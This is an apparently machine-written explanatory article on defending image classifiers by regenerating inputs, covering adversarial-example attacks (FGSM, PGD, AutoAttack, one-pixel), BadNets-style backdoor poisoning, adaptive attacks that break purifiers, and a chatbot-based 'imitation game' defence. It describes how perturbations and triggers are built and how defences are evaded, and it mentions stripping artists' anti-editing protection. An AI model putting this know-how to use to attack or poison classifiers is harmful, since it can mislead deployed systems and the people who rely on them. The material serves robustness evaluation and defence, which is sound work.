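# Defending image classifiers by regenerating the input: the imitation-game approach and its limits

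## Adversarial images, backdoors and defences that rewrite the input

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "church" or "golf ball". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers train the network by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it gives the right labels. These networks have two well-known weaknesses. A change to a picture that is too small for a person to notice can make the network give the wrong label. Someone who tampers with the training pictures can also plant a hidden rule in the network that takes effect when an image contains a chosen mark.

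One family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model (a model that produces images) to rewrite every incoming picture before it reaches the classifier. *Imitation Game for Adversarial Disillusion with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Generative AI* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach furthest. In its "imitation game", ChatGPT generates a new picture of the same object from the incoming image, without trying to recover the original pixels.

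### Adversarial examples and the limit on the change

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its correct label. A computer stores x as a long list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The classifier calculates a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Suppose f labels x correctly. An adversarial example is then an image

x' = x + δ, with f(x') ≠ y,

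where δ, the perturbation, stays within some agreed limit. Without a limit the definition would be empty, since an attacker could swap in a picture of something else.

The usual limit, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, caps the change to any single colour value at ε. Many tests set ε to 8/255. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness), so the attacker can move every value up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. In a grey picture, a pixel at level 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Attack programs clip the result to valid values, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, so a pixel at level 3 cannot go below 0. A different limit, on ‖δ‖₀, caps how many pixels can change, but not by how much.

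Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why changing each colour value by only 3% can fool a classifier. Much of a network's computation is close to a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε, in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so at 8/255 the sum rises by about 4,700 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same strength does far less damage because its effects on the sum mostly cancel out.

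### How attackers find the perturbation

Training changes the classifier's weights to lower a loss L(f(x), y), a number that is high when the classifier's answer f(x) is far from the correct label y. Most attacks instead hold the weights fixed and change the picture to raise the loss. They use the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for every colour value in the picture, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply it rises.

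The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It moves every colour value by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this one step with ε set to a quarter of the pixel range made a simple classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step of size α as

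x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) ),

where Π pulls any value that has strayed outside the limit back to the nearest permitted one. They also started the search from many random points within the limit. For five test images from each of two collections they tried 100,000 starting points per image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

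PGD requires someone to choose the step size α, and a poor choice makes a weak classifier look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Automatic PGD (APGD), which removes that choice. APGD starts with a large step of 2ε and checks progress at set points in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best image it has found. Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two attacks of other kinds into a package called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported.

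The few-pixel attack uses no gradient. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, change one, three or five pixels by any amount. Each candidate perturbation lists the position and new colour of every pixel it alters. The program starts with 400 random candidates. In each of up to 100 rounds, it blends existing candidates to make 400 new ones and keeps a new candidate only if it shifts the classifier's probabilities more than its parent does. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing a single pixel changed the label of 16% of the test images for AlexNet, an older network. On the small 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, the rate was 23% to 35%, depending on the network.

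### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

Unlike these attacks, which exploit the mistakes of an honestly trained classifier, a backdoor attack begins during training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads a trained one. The malicious trainer copies some of the training images, stamps a small pattern (the trigger) on each copy, gives the copies a chosen false label, and trains normally on the clean and poisoned images together. The network learns the task, but it also learns to give the false label to images that carry the trigger.

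The customer's usual check does not catch this. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner. With the single pixel and one target digit, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network assigned the planted label to more than 99.9% of images with the trigger. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training data. Gu and colleagues also trained a traffic-sign detector with a trigger the size of a Post-it note, and it labelled over 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

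An adversarial perturbation is usually faint, spread across the picture and calculated separately for each image. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, can be plainly visible and the same every time, because the backdoor is already in the model's weights. Chang and colleagues call the change that makes an adversarial example a "deductive" stimulus, and the backdoor with its trigger an "inductive" illusion.

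### Rewriting the image first

A rewriting defence puts a second program G in front of the classifier f and returns f(G(x')) instead of f(x'). It succeeds when f(G(x')) = y.

Regenerating the input is appealing partly because it is more convenient than the main alternative, adversarial training, which feeds the network attacked images during training. Engineers must then retrain the classifier and decide beforehand which perturbations to prepare it for. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, and it still labelled only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. G needs no access to the classifier's weights. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, note that a transformation of the input works with any classification model without retraining, and *Purify++* (2023) describes purification models as parts that engineers can plug into an existing system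 with minor modifications. The defender also need not know the attack. If G keeps the object and drops everything else, it should remove both faint perturbations and corner stickers, so the owner of a backdoored classifier would be safer even without knowing about the backdoor.

When G is a generative model, the defence is called purification. Some purifiers attempt restoration, which means recovering the original clean image, so that G(x') is close to x. Others, including the imitation game, attempt regeneration, which means making a new image with the same content but not necessarily the same pixels. In the imitation game, the model that does this is called the imitator.

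Many purifiers are diffusion models, which learn to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into noise. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a survey, describes the usual form. The forward process adds a little Gaussian noise in each of T steps, and a formula gives the result after t steps directly: x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z, where x₀ is the clean image, z is pure noise and ᾱ_t shrinks towards zero as t grows. A network learns to undo the steps one at a time. To generate a new image, the program starts with pure noise and runs all the reverse steps. To purify an existing image, DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), runs the forward process only far enough to mask the perturbation while keeping the main shapes, then runs the reverse steps from there. Too little noise leaves the perturbation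 in place, while too much may change the object itself.

Two measures describe how well these defences work. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly with the defence in place. It matters because G rewrites every image, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with. Robust accuracy is the share of images still labelled correctly under a stated attack, and it depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

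### What the attacker may know

The weakest attacker in most tests has a copy of the classifier f but does not know that G exists. This attacker calculates δ with FGSM or PGD and submits x'. An attacker can also work without a copy of f. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. In their digit experiments, examples made on an adversarially trained network raised the error of an ordinary one to 40.9%. An attacker can therefore calculate adversarial examples on a surrogate model they can inspect and use them against a different model, which is called a transfer attack.

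A much stronger attacker sees the whole pipeline, with the weights of both f and G, and can calculate gradients through the two together.

A query-only attacker can only submit pictures to the running system and read the labels or probabilities it returns. The few-pixel attack works this way and may need some 40,000 queries for one image, while Square Attack, the query-only part of AutoAttack, uses 5,000. Not knowing about the defence hinders such an attacker less than might be expected, because every result comes from f(G(x')) and the search therefore takes G into account.

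Papers that report "black-box" robustness may have run quite different tests, because they use the term differently. Su and colleagues use it for an attacker who has no gradients, while Räber and colleagues use it for an attacker who does not know about the defence but may well have the classifier's gradients.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is computed against the classifier alone, while an adaptive attack targets the whole pipeline, including the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), add that the attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defender has completely specified the defence, and gets another turn if the defender then changes anything.

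Räber and colleagues give a simple example of the gap. For G they used JPEG compression, which is not a generative model but saves space by discarding fine detail. They put it in front of ResNet50, a standard classifier, and attacked ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | What the attacker's gradients cover | Accuracy with JPEG in place |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.30% |
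| PGD, fixed | the classifier only | 60.76% |
| PGD, adaptive | the classifier and a smoothed version of JPEG | 5.19% |
| PGD, adaptive | the classifier and a network trained to mimic JPEG | 0.24% |

In the second row, accuracy with the JPEG defence falls by less than ten percentage points, but in the last row the classifier labels only about one image in 400 correctly. The classifier, defence and perturbation size are the same throughout, and only the attacker's search method changes.

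The results differ because the two attacks maximise different losses. A fixed attack looks for a δ that raises L(f(x + δ), y). It does not favour perturbations that survive compression, so JPEG removes many of them. An adaptive attack raises L(f(G(x + δ)), y), which rules out any perturbation that G would remove. The high score in the second row therefore measures only how fragile one batch of perturbations was. It does not rule out sturdier ones within the same limit, which existed here for nearly every image.

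Adaptive attacks on generative defences take more work, because the generator may be slow, random or hard to differentiate. Attackers mainly use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random runs, and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a step that is hard to differentiate with a similar one that has a usable gradient, as in the last row of the table. DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell as such attacks improved. According to *ADBM* (2024), Nie and colleagues originally reported 71.29%, the stronger procedure of Lee and Kim gave 51.13%, and the attack in *ADBM* itself gave 45.83%. The first figure was far too high, but DiffPure, unlike JPEG, kept a good part of its benefit.

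A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because further attacks can lower it but not raise it. When several attacks are used, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. If one attack fools the classifier on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 30, the robust accuracy is 40%, although each attack alone would give 70%.

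Fixed attacks are useful as a first filter, since a defence that fails against them needs no further study. Carlini and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), call resistance to them "necessary but not sufficient" and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. A paper's report of adaptive testing is not sufficient evidence either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had all attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated because each defence needs an attack designed and tuned for it.

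## Choosing how much of the input to keep

The designer of a rewriting program G has to decide how closely its output should follow the input image. JPEG compression returns almost the same pixels, while a dialogue model can redraw the object from scratch, as in the imitation game. Most published designs fall between these two and differ mainly in which parts of the input can still influence the output.

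Whatever G keeps from the input can help the classifier, but it can also carry the attack. If G preserves the outline of a church tower, the classifier can recognise the church, but an attacker can try to alter the picture so that G produces a different outline. A program that returned the same grey square for every input would resist all attacks, but it would also remove everything the classifier needs to tell images apart. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off between keeping the content of the clean image and removing the perturbation completely.

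### What information theory allows

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts the trade in general terms. Processing a picture cannot add information about the scene, the attacker or anything else that G can learn about only from that picture. In symbols, for any such unknown A,

I(A; G(x')) ≤ I(A; x'),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

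A could be the breed of a dog in a photograph. If noise has wiped out the markings that separate a husky from a malamute, G can still draw a convincing dog, because it learned from many pictures what dogs look like, but the breed will be a guess. A could also be the false label that the attacker wants. In that case, the defender hopes that the output contains no information about A. The inequality allows this but does not guarantee it, since it only rules out an increase in information about A.

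Purification can still raise accuracy, because accuracy also depends on how well the classifier uses the information it gets. An attacked picture of a church still contains plenty of information about the church, since people can recognize it. The classifier fails to use that information, but G may turn the picture into a form that the classifier handles correctly.

A design that keeps less of the input moves part of the risk from the classifier to the generator, G. In principle G could keep very little, since picking one of 1,000 ImageNet labels takes just under 10 bits, while an uncompressed 224 × 224 colour image takes up about 1.2 million. But to keep only the object's identity, G has to recognise the object first, and an attacker can then try to make it recognise the wrong one.

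### Why noise can hide a perturbation without erasing it

The usual explanation for why DiffPure's added noise works is based on one colour value at a time. After t steps, the perturbation has shrunk to √ᾱ_t · δ, and the added noise has a standard deviation of √(1 − ᾱ_t). Wang and colleagues look for a number of steps that adds enough noise to "submerge" the perturbation but keeps most of the picture.

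A worked example shows what this explanation leaves out. In a common version of the process, time runs from 0 to 1 and the noise rate β rises steadily from 0.1 to 20. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, use these rates and give the formula ᾱ(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds). Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, list DiffPure's stopping point for ImageNet as step 150 of 1,000, which is time 0.15. The integral is then

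0.1 × 0.15 + 19.9 × 0.15² / 2 ≈ 0.239,

so ᾱ ≈ 0.79. The picture keeps √0.79 ≈ 0.89 of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.21 ≈ 0.46.

Diffusion models usually work with colour values from −1 to 1, a range 2 units wide, so a change of 8/255 of the range becomes 0.063. Shrinking reduces it to 0.056, or about 0.12 standard deviations of the noise, which is too small to detect in a single pixel.

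A classifier, however, combines all 150,528 colour values. Imagine an observer who has both the clean picture and the perturbation, and wants to know whether a noisy picture contains the perturbation. The observer subtracts the clean picture (faded to the same contrast), multiplies each remaining value by the matching value of δ, and adds up the products. Every contribution from the perturbation is positive, so their total grows in proportion to the number of values, n. The contributions from the noise are negative as often as positive, and their total grows only in proportion to √n. If the attacker has changed every value by the full amount, the perturbation stands out √150,528 ≈ 388 times more clearly than in one pixel:

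√ᾱ · ‖δ‖₂ / √(1 − ᾱ) ≈ 0.12 × 388 ≈ 47 standard deviations.

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In practice, chance alone would never produce a reading of 47.

Both figures depend on the settings. Fu and colleagues give DiffPure's stopping time as 0.075, which would roughly double them, to 0.25 and 95. Using colour values from 0 to 1 would halve them. In every case, the noise hides the perturbation in each pixel but leaves it easy to detect across the whole picture. The program would have to keep adding noise until about time 0.80 to bring the 47 down to 1, and by then the picture would keep only 4% of its contrast.

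A large object such as a church tower survives moderate noise because it covers thousands of pixels, and their combined evidence outweighs the noise. But Gaussian noise affects the tower and the adversarial perturbation alike, so any noise level that removes the perturbation may also remove the tower.

The attack may still fail. The denoising network has neither the clean picture nor δ, so it estimates what a natural image would look like, and it may well remove the remaining pattern along with the noise. But the removal then depends on a neural network, and an adaptive attacker can search for patterns that the network leaves in place or turns into something worse. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out a related gap in DiffPure's theory. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases, but this does not guarantee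 that the denoised image will belong to the same class as the original.

### Discarding detail, and knowing when to stop

JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the finest. This rounding can remove a faint perturbation. But it involves no random noise, so an attacker can predict it, and JPEG failed under adaptive attack in the test by Räber and colleagues.

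DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every picture. DiffCAP, from Fu and colleagues, decides separately for each one. The authors designed it for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them. DiffCAP works as follows:

1. Add a little noise, moving time forward by 0.01.
2. Run the noisy picture through an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) representing its content.
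3. Compare the new embedding with the previous one. If their cosine similarity is below 0.96, add more noise.
4. Once it reaches 0.96, stop and let a diffusion model remove the noise.

Fu and colleagues set the threshold using 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. They added noise to both images in each pair until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, then used the clean group's average score as the threshold.

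They also proved that, under certain assumptions, adding enough noise restores the correct label. The theorem's condition compares the noise with the perturbation's total length. If the classifier labels noisy copies of the clean picture correctly 99% of the time and gives no other label more than 1% of the time, the perturbation must be shorter than about 2.3 noise standard deviations. In practice, DiffCAP usually stops before time 0.075, when a change of 2/255 to every colour value would still be about 24 standard deviations long by the earlier calculation. The theorem therefore does not explain DiffCAP's results, and the denoiser must be responsible for most of them.

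The results show that the best amount to keep depends on the task. The table gives scores for LLaVA, a vision-language model, under a fixed attack with a limit of 4/255. For COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the score measures how well the model's captions match captions written by people, and it can exceed 100. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in pictures, and its score is a percentage. JPEG-DL is a version of JPEG compression with trainable settings.

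| Defence | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6 | 21.1 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3 | 28.9 |

JPEG-DL keeps small lettering legible and lowers the score on clean TextVQA images by only 2.5 points, but it leaves part of the attack in place. DiffPure removes nearly all the effect of this fixed attack, but also much of the lettering. DiffCAP adds less noise and recovers about half of what DiffPure loses. Small differences between the scores mean little, because each test used only 500 images. The undefended COCO score on clean images was 115.5 in this test and 125.9 in another of the paper's tests.

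Fu and colleagues also attacked the whole pipeline with BPDA and EOT at 8/255, which lowered LLaVA's COCO score with DiffCAP from 122.2 to 114.9. An attacker might do better by targeting the stopping rule. A perturbation that kept successive embeddings similar from the start would make DiffCAP stop before adding much noise.

### Pulling the result back towards the input

Wang and colleagues use guided diffusion, which they call GDMP, to add more noise without ending up with a different object. At each denoising step the program measures the distance between the current image and a copy of the input with the same amount of noise, then shifts the image to reduce that distance. The strength of the pull is

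s_t = a · 3√(1 − ᾱ_t) / (γ√ᾱ_t),

where γ is the limit on the perturbation and a is a constant that the engineer sets by experiment. The pull is strong early on, when noise dominates the copy, and weakens as the noise clears and the perturbation re-emerges.

The attacked picture guides the process, since the defender has no clean one. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the GDMP method, acknowledge that guidance that is too strong would bring the perturbation back. On CIFAR-10, with four rounds of 36 steps each, guidance raised accuracy under a fixed attack from 88.74% to 90.10%. Nguyen and colleagues argue that guidance does rebuild perturbations, and report that GDMP does poorly when the attacker has the full gradients.

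Their own design, the Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defense (NADD), uses much more noise and a much stronger pull. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 16. Each denoising step then combines the diffusion model's update with a correction towards a target picture. The target is the input plus a random displacement whose length lies between a minimum and a maximum, so the possible targets form a ring around the input. NADD switches off the correction before the end, so the diffusion model finishes alone. It can also add fresh noise at each denoising step.

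On the −1 to 1 scale, an 8/255 change to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 3.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 16 nearly erases this perturbation, which is only about 0.2 standard deviations long even along its own direction. The correction then restores the perturbation. When Nguyen and colleagues left the correction on to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero, which they attribute to the diffusion model reconstructing the perturbation.

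The ring does little to prevent that. The authors suggest a maximum displacement of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, in a random direction, so the target still contains almost the whole perturbation. The protection seems to come mainly from switching the correction off early enough. Switching it off earlier raised accuracy under attacks that cap the change to each colour value but lowered clean accuracy. They chose a switch-off point that kept clean accuracy above 90%.

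### Adding a caption or an edge map

Another way to preserve the object is to describe it in a separate caption. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (LGAP; Singh and Subramanyam, 2023) first captions the input image with a network called BLIP. It then adds noise to a compressed version of the image and denoises it with a diffusion model that also receives the caption. If the caption mentions a truck, it can guide the model to draw one even where noise has blurred the shape.

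Singh and Subramanyam show an attacked image of a truck that the classifier labels as a ship, while BLIP's caption still contains the word "truck". The attacker targeted the classifier, so the example shows only that this perturbation did not transfer to BLIP. The paper includes no run without the caption, so readers can't tell how much the caption contributes. LGAP is also less convenient than most purifiers because Singh and Subramanyam retrained their CIFAR classifier for 15 passes over purified images.

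Lei and colleagues avoid captions because an attacker can target the captioning network, and a false caption would steer the diffusion model towards the wrong object. Their One Step Control Purification (OSCP) instead uses an edge map, a line drawing that marks where brightness changes sharply. A fixed formula produces the map, so there are no trained weights for an attacker to exploit. OSCP adds noise to a compressed version of the picture, then removes it in a single step, guided by the edge map. Lei and colleagues also trained the denoiser on attacked images, which makes OSCP partly a form of adversarial training.

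The edge map still comes from the attacked picture, and an attacker can change edges as well as captions. In the reported tests, the map mostly helped to preserve the object. Without the special training, adding it raised clean accuracy from 75.0% to 77.0% and accuracy under a fixed attack from 72.4% to 73.2%.

Lei and colleagues also measured the trade directly by changing the amount of noise. They used a fixed PGD attack at 8/255 on 500 ImageNet photographs:

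| Noise steps (of 1,000) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under fixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.2% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 81.4% | 56.0% |
| 100 | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| 200 | 79.2% | 66.4% |
| 250 | 76.6% | 68.4% |

The first 100 steps do not reduce accuracy on clean images. Going from 200 to 250 steps raises accuracy under attack by 2 points but lowers it on clean images by 2.6 points, which is a poor trade for a system that receives few attacked images.

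### Redrawing the picture from an instruction

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EditorClean, which regenerates the input using an image editor that follows written instructions. EditorClean adds light noise to the input and places it on the left half of a double picture. The instruction describes the right half as the same scene with the noise removed, and the editor fills in that half. The editor is FLUX.1-fill-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model that the authors adapted with about 2,000 pairs of noisy and clean images.

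EditorClean redraws every pixel, but it tries to restore the image rather than regenerate it. Its training penalises every difference between the new pixels and the original ones, and the editor can see the whole input. Redrawing every pixel therefore does not by itself make a defence independent of the input.

Some artists and photographers add perturbations to their pictures to stop other people from altering them with AI editing tools. Zhao and colleagues tested EditorClean as a way to remove this protection, so here the person using the purifier is the attacker. The perturbations were limited to 16/255 and targeted a different model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which corresponds to a fixed attack. For pictures protected with DiffusionGuard, purification raised the similarity between edits of the protected picture and edits of the clean one from 15.24 to 19.32 decibels. Zhao and colleagues did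 not measure classification accuracy, so the test gives only indirect support for using such an editor in front of a classifier.

In the paper's comparison using the MIST protection method, a patch-by-patch version of DiffPure produced images that looked closer to the originals than EditorClean's did, but editing worked better after EditorClean (17.87 decibels against 16.08). A purified image can look closer to the original and still contain more of what made the attack work, so a designer should not choose a purifier by image quality alone.

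### Reported accuracy under fixed and adaptive attack

The next table lists the main classification results that the designers report for their own systems. The results cannot be ranked against each other because the classifiers, test images and attack strengths differ.

| Design | Images | Clean accuracy | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDMP | CIFAR-10 | 93.50% | 90.10% (8/255) | 79.57% (8/255) |
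| LGAP | CIFAR-10 | 90.03% | 71.68% (8/255) | 44.96% (8/255) |
| LGAP | ImageNet | 69.09% | 52.73% (4/255) | 45.31% (4/255) |
| NADD | CIFAR-10 | 90.22% | – | 59.52% (8/255) |
| NADD | ImageNet | 76.23% | – | 44.23% (4/255) |
| DiffCAP | ImageNet-R | 87.2% | 81.1% (4/255) | – |
| OSCP | ImageNet | 77.63% | 74.19% (4/255) | 59.0% (8/255) |

OSCP scored 74.19% in the fixed ImageNet test and DiffPure scored 73.02%, though stronger adaptive attacks lower DiffPure's accuracy considerably. OSCP's main advantage in that test is speed. Lei and colleagues report that it takes 0.1 seconds per image, while DiffPure takes about 11 on the same hardware.

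Some of the adaptive figures are more trustworthy than others. Nguyen and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on NADD, using the same type of CIFAR-10 classifier and the same limit of 8/255. BPDA with EOT, which approximates the gradients, left accuracy at 85.24%, while PGD with EOT, which used the full gradients of the diffusion process, reduced it to 59.52%. GDMP's 79.57% comes from BPDA with EOT and may be too high by a similar margin. LGAP was tested against an even cruder version, in which BPDA treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. The attacker's gradients then contain no information about the caption or the diffusion model, so the test did not include an attempt to mislead BLIP.

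NADD's ImageNet figure, which its authors present as a record, comes from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left NADD with 71.09% accuracy, nearly 12 points more than PGD with EOT did, so a better attack could also lower the ImageNet figure. OSCP's adaptive result depends heavily on the classifier. The attack took only ten steps and left 59.0% accuracy with ResNet-50 but 34.1% with ViT-B/16.

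## Building the imitation step

The purifiers described so far all build the new picture from the old one. Chang and colleagues instead give the picture to a chatbot with a fixed written instruction, and the chatbot draws the object again. This method needs no training. The builder must decide how to word the instruction and whether the part of the system that draws can use the incoming picture or only a description of it.

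### The goal, the formula and the prompt

The method covers both kinds of attack with one description of the input:

x' = x + δ + ι, with f(x') ≠ y,

where δ is an adversarial perturbation and ι is the trigger of a backdoor. The defender wants a new picture x̃ that the classifier labels correctly, and obtains it from a generative model G and a prompt π:

x̃ = G(x', π), with the goal f(x̃) = y.

The defender does not know the label y when a picture arrives, and G has no access to f. A builder therefore needs test pictures with known labels to check whether the method reaches its goal.

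Chang and colleagues also give a more general aim for defences of this kind, which is to make f(x̃) as close as possible to f(x), the classifier's answer on the clean picture. This differs from the aim f(x̃) = y when the classifier gets the clean picture wrong, because the general aim would then require the classifier to repeat its mistake on the new picture. The two aims coincide in their experiments, which used only pictures that the classifier labels correctly when clean. For a classifier that makes ordinary errors, f(x̃) = y is the more useful goal.

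The prompt is a single paragraph that takes the chatbot through four stages:

1. Assume no knowledge of the main object and treat it "as if encountering it for the first time".
2. Look closely at the object and note its key features.
3. Form an internal representation of it.
4. Draw a photorealistic replica that people and machines can both recognise.

According to Chang and colleagues, a suitable prompt should make the model keep the essential features and remove malicious artefacts. Their example directs the model to the main object, with no mention of artefacts or attacks. A sticker in the corner or a film of noise is not part of that object, so the model is unlikely to draw either. The prompt also leaves out the classifier's list of labels, so a builder can use the same wording for ten classes or a thousand. The request for photorealism probably matters because the classifier learned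 from photographs and might fail on a sketch.

### What role play and the intermediate steps should add

The first stage uses role play, in which the user asks a model to respond as if it were someone else or in a different situation. Chang and colleagues use it to make the model's perception independent of its knowledge about the object. They do not explain how this protects the classifier, but a plausible reason is that it spreads the evidence over several features. An attacker would then have to corrupt several observations at once, such as a white sphere, small round dents and short grass, instead of changing only the name "golf ball".

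But prior knowledge can also help the defender. A model that has learned what golf balls look like can ignore an odd texture on one of them, yet the role-play instruction is to set that knowledge aside. The instruction cannot delete anything from the model's weights. Chang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, because the model has learned from so much material that they could not analyse how it would imitate a completely unknown object.

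The remaining stages use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Chang and colleagues expect this to draw out more of the model's ability and make the process easier to interpret. The third stage does little for interpretation, because any network that processes a picture forms an internal representation of it, whether or not it is told to, and the builder can't read that representation. A written description would be more useful, because the builder could store it and compare it with the picture.

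The paper reports no run that leaves out either technique to measure its contribution, and none that uses a plain request such as "redraw this object". The imitation game scored 94% to 97% under the attacks in the paper, but a much shorter prompt might have done as well.

A builder can test whether the role play and the steps each help by running the same attacked pictures with four prompts that contain both, only the role play, only the steps, or neither. The test needs far more than the paper's 100 pictures, where a difference of two percentage points is only two pictures. It also needs repeating for each new image model. The thinking mode described in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 already adds reasoning before the drawing starts. OpenAI also lets developers set how much its newer image models plan before they draw, and warns that more planning can introduce unwanted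 changes. With such models, the steps in the prompt may duplicate work the system already does.

### The argument against matching the original pixels

Chang and colleagues contrast their method with restoration, whose aim they write as x̃ ≈ x' but describe in words as similarity to the original picture, which would be x̃ ≈ x. The formula is probably a slip, since a program that returned the attacked picture unchanged would satisfy it perfectly. The two aims are close in pixel terms, because a result within r of x' on every colour value is within r + ε of x. But the argument against fidelity depends on which picture the purifier's output has to resemble, because x' contains the perturbation and x does not.

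The argument is that people use only the classifier's label and never look at the regenerated image x̃, so x̃ may differ from the original in every pixel as long as the classifier still returns y. Requiring similar pixels would force the purifier to preserve part of the perturbation, with no benefit to the user.

This argument is convincing when the purifier has to stay close to x'. NADD, for example, failed when its correction stayed on to the end. The argument is much weaker against staying close to x, because a perfect restorer would return x itself, which contains no perturbation. With a faint attack at 8/255, every colour value in x is within 8 levels of its value in x', so even a strict rule about closeness to the input can still allow the purifier to return x.

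To erase a visible trigger, such as a white sticker in a dark corner, a purifier has to change some colour values by almost the full 255 levels, which a strict fidelity rule would forbid. Giving up fidelity should therefore help more against visible triggers than against faint perturbations.

The argument also has a hidden premise: the imitator itself must recognise the object correctly. Let q be the probability that it does, and let a be the share of its correct replicas that the classifier labels correctly. Leaving aside the rare cases in which a wrong drawing happens to get the right label,

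accuracy ≈ q · a.

If q is 0.98 and a is 0.97, the system labels about 95% of pictures correctly. If an attacker lowers q to 0.40, accuracy falls to about 39%, even if every replica is a clean and convincing picture. A fixed attack is not designed to lower q, so high accuracy under such an attack is consistent with the premise but is a weak test of it.

Fidelity to the input gives some protection when the imitator is wrong. A restorer that has to stay close to the input may misidentify a golf ball and still return something round and white on grass. Without that constraint, the imitator can return a perfect picture of an egg, and the classifier cannot detect the error.

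If q is high, the system may not need a drawing. The chatbot could instead choose a label from the classifier's list, with an accuracy of roughly q, which is at least as high as q · a. Drawing may still be worthwhile if the chatbot can reproduce features that it cannot match to the right label, for instance in a specialised collection of machine parts. Chang and colleagues compared their method with JPEG compression and DiffPure but not with the chatbot's own label, and anyone who builds such a system should include that comparison.

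### What reached the generator

Chang and colleagues describe their imitator as ChatGPT combined with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator at the time. They write that the system interpreted the prompts and then used the "latent representation" to generate the image. A latent representation is a list of numbers inside a network, so this wording suggests that features of the uploaded picture went directly into the generator.

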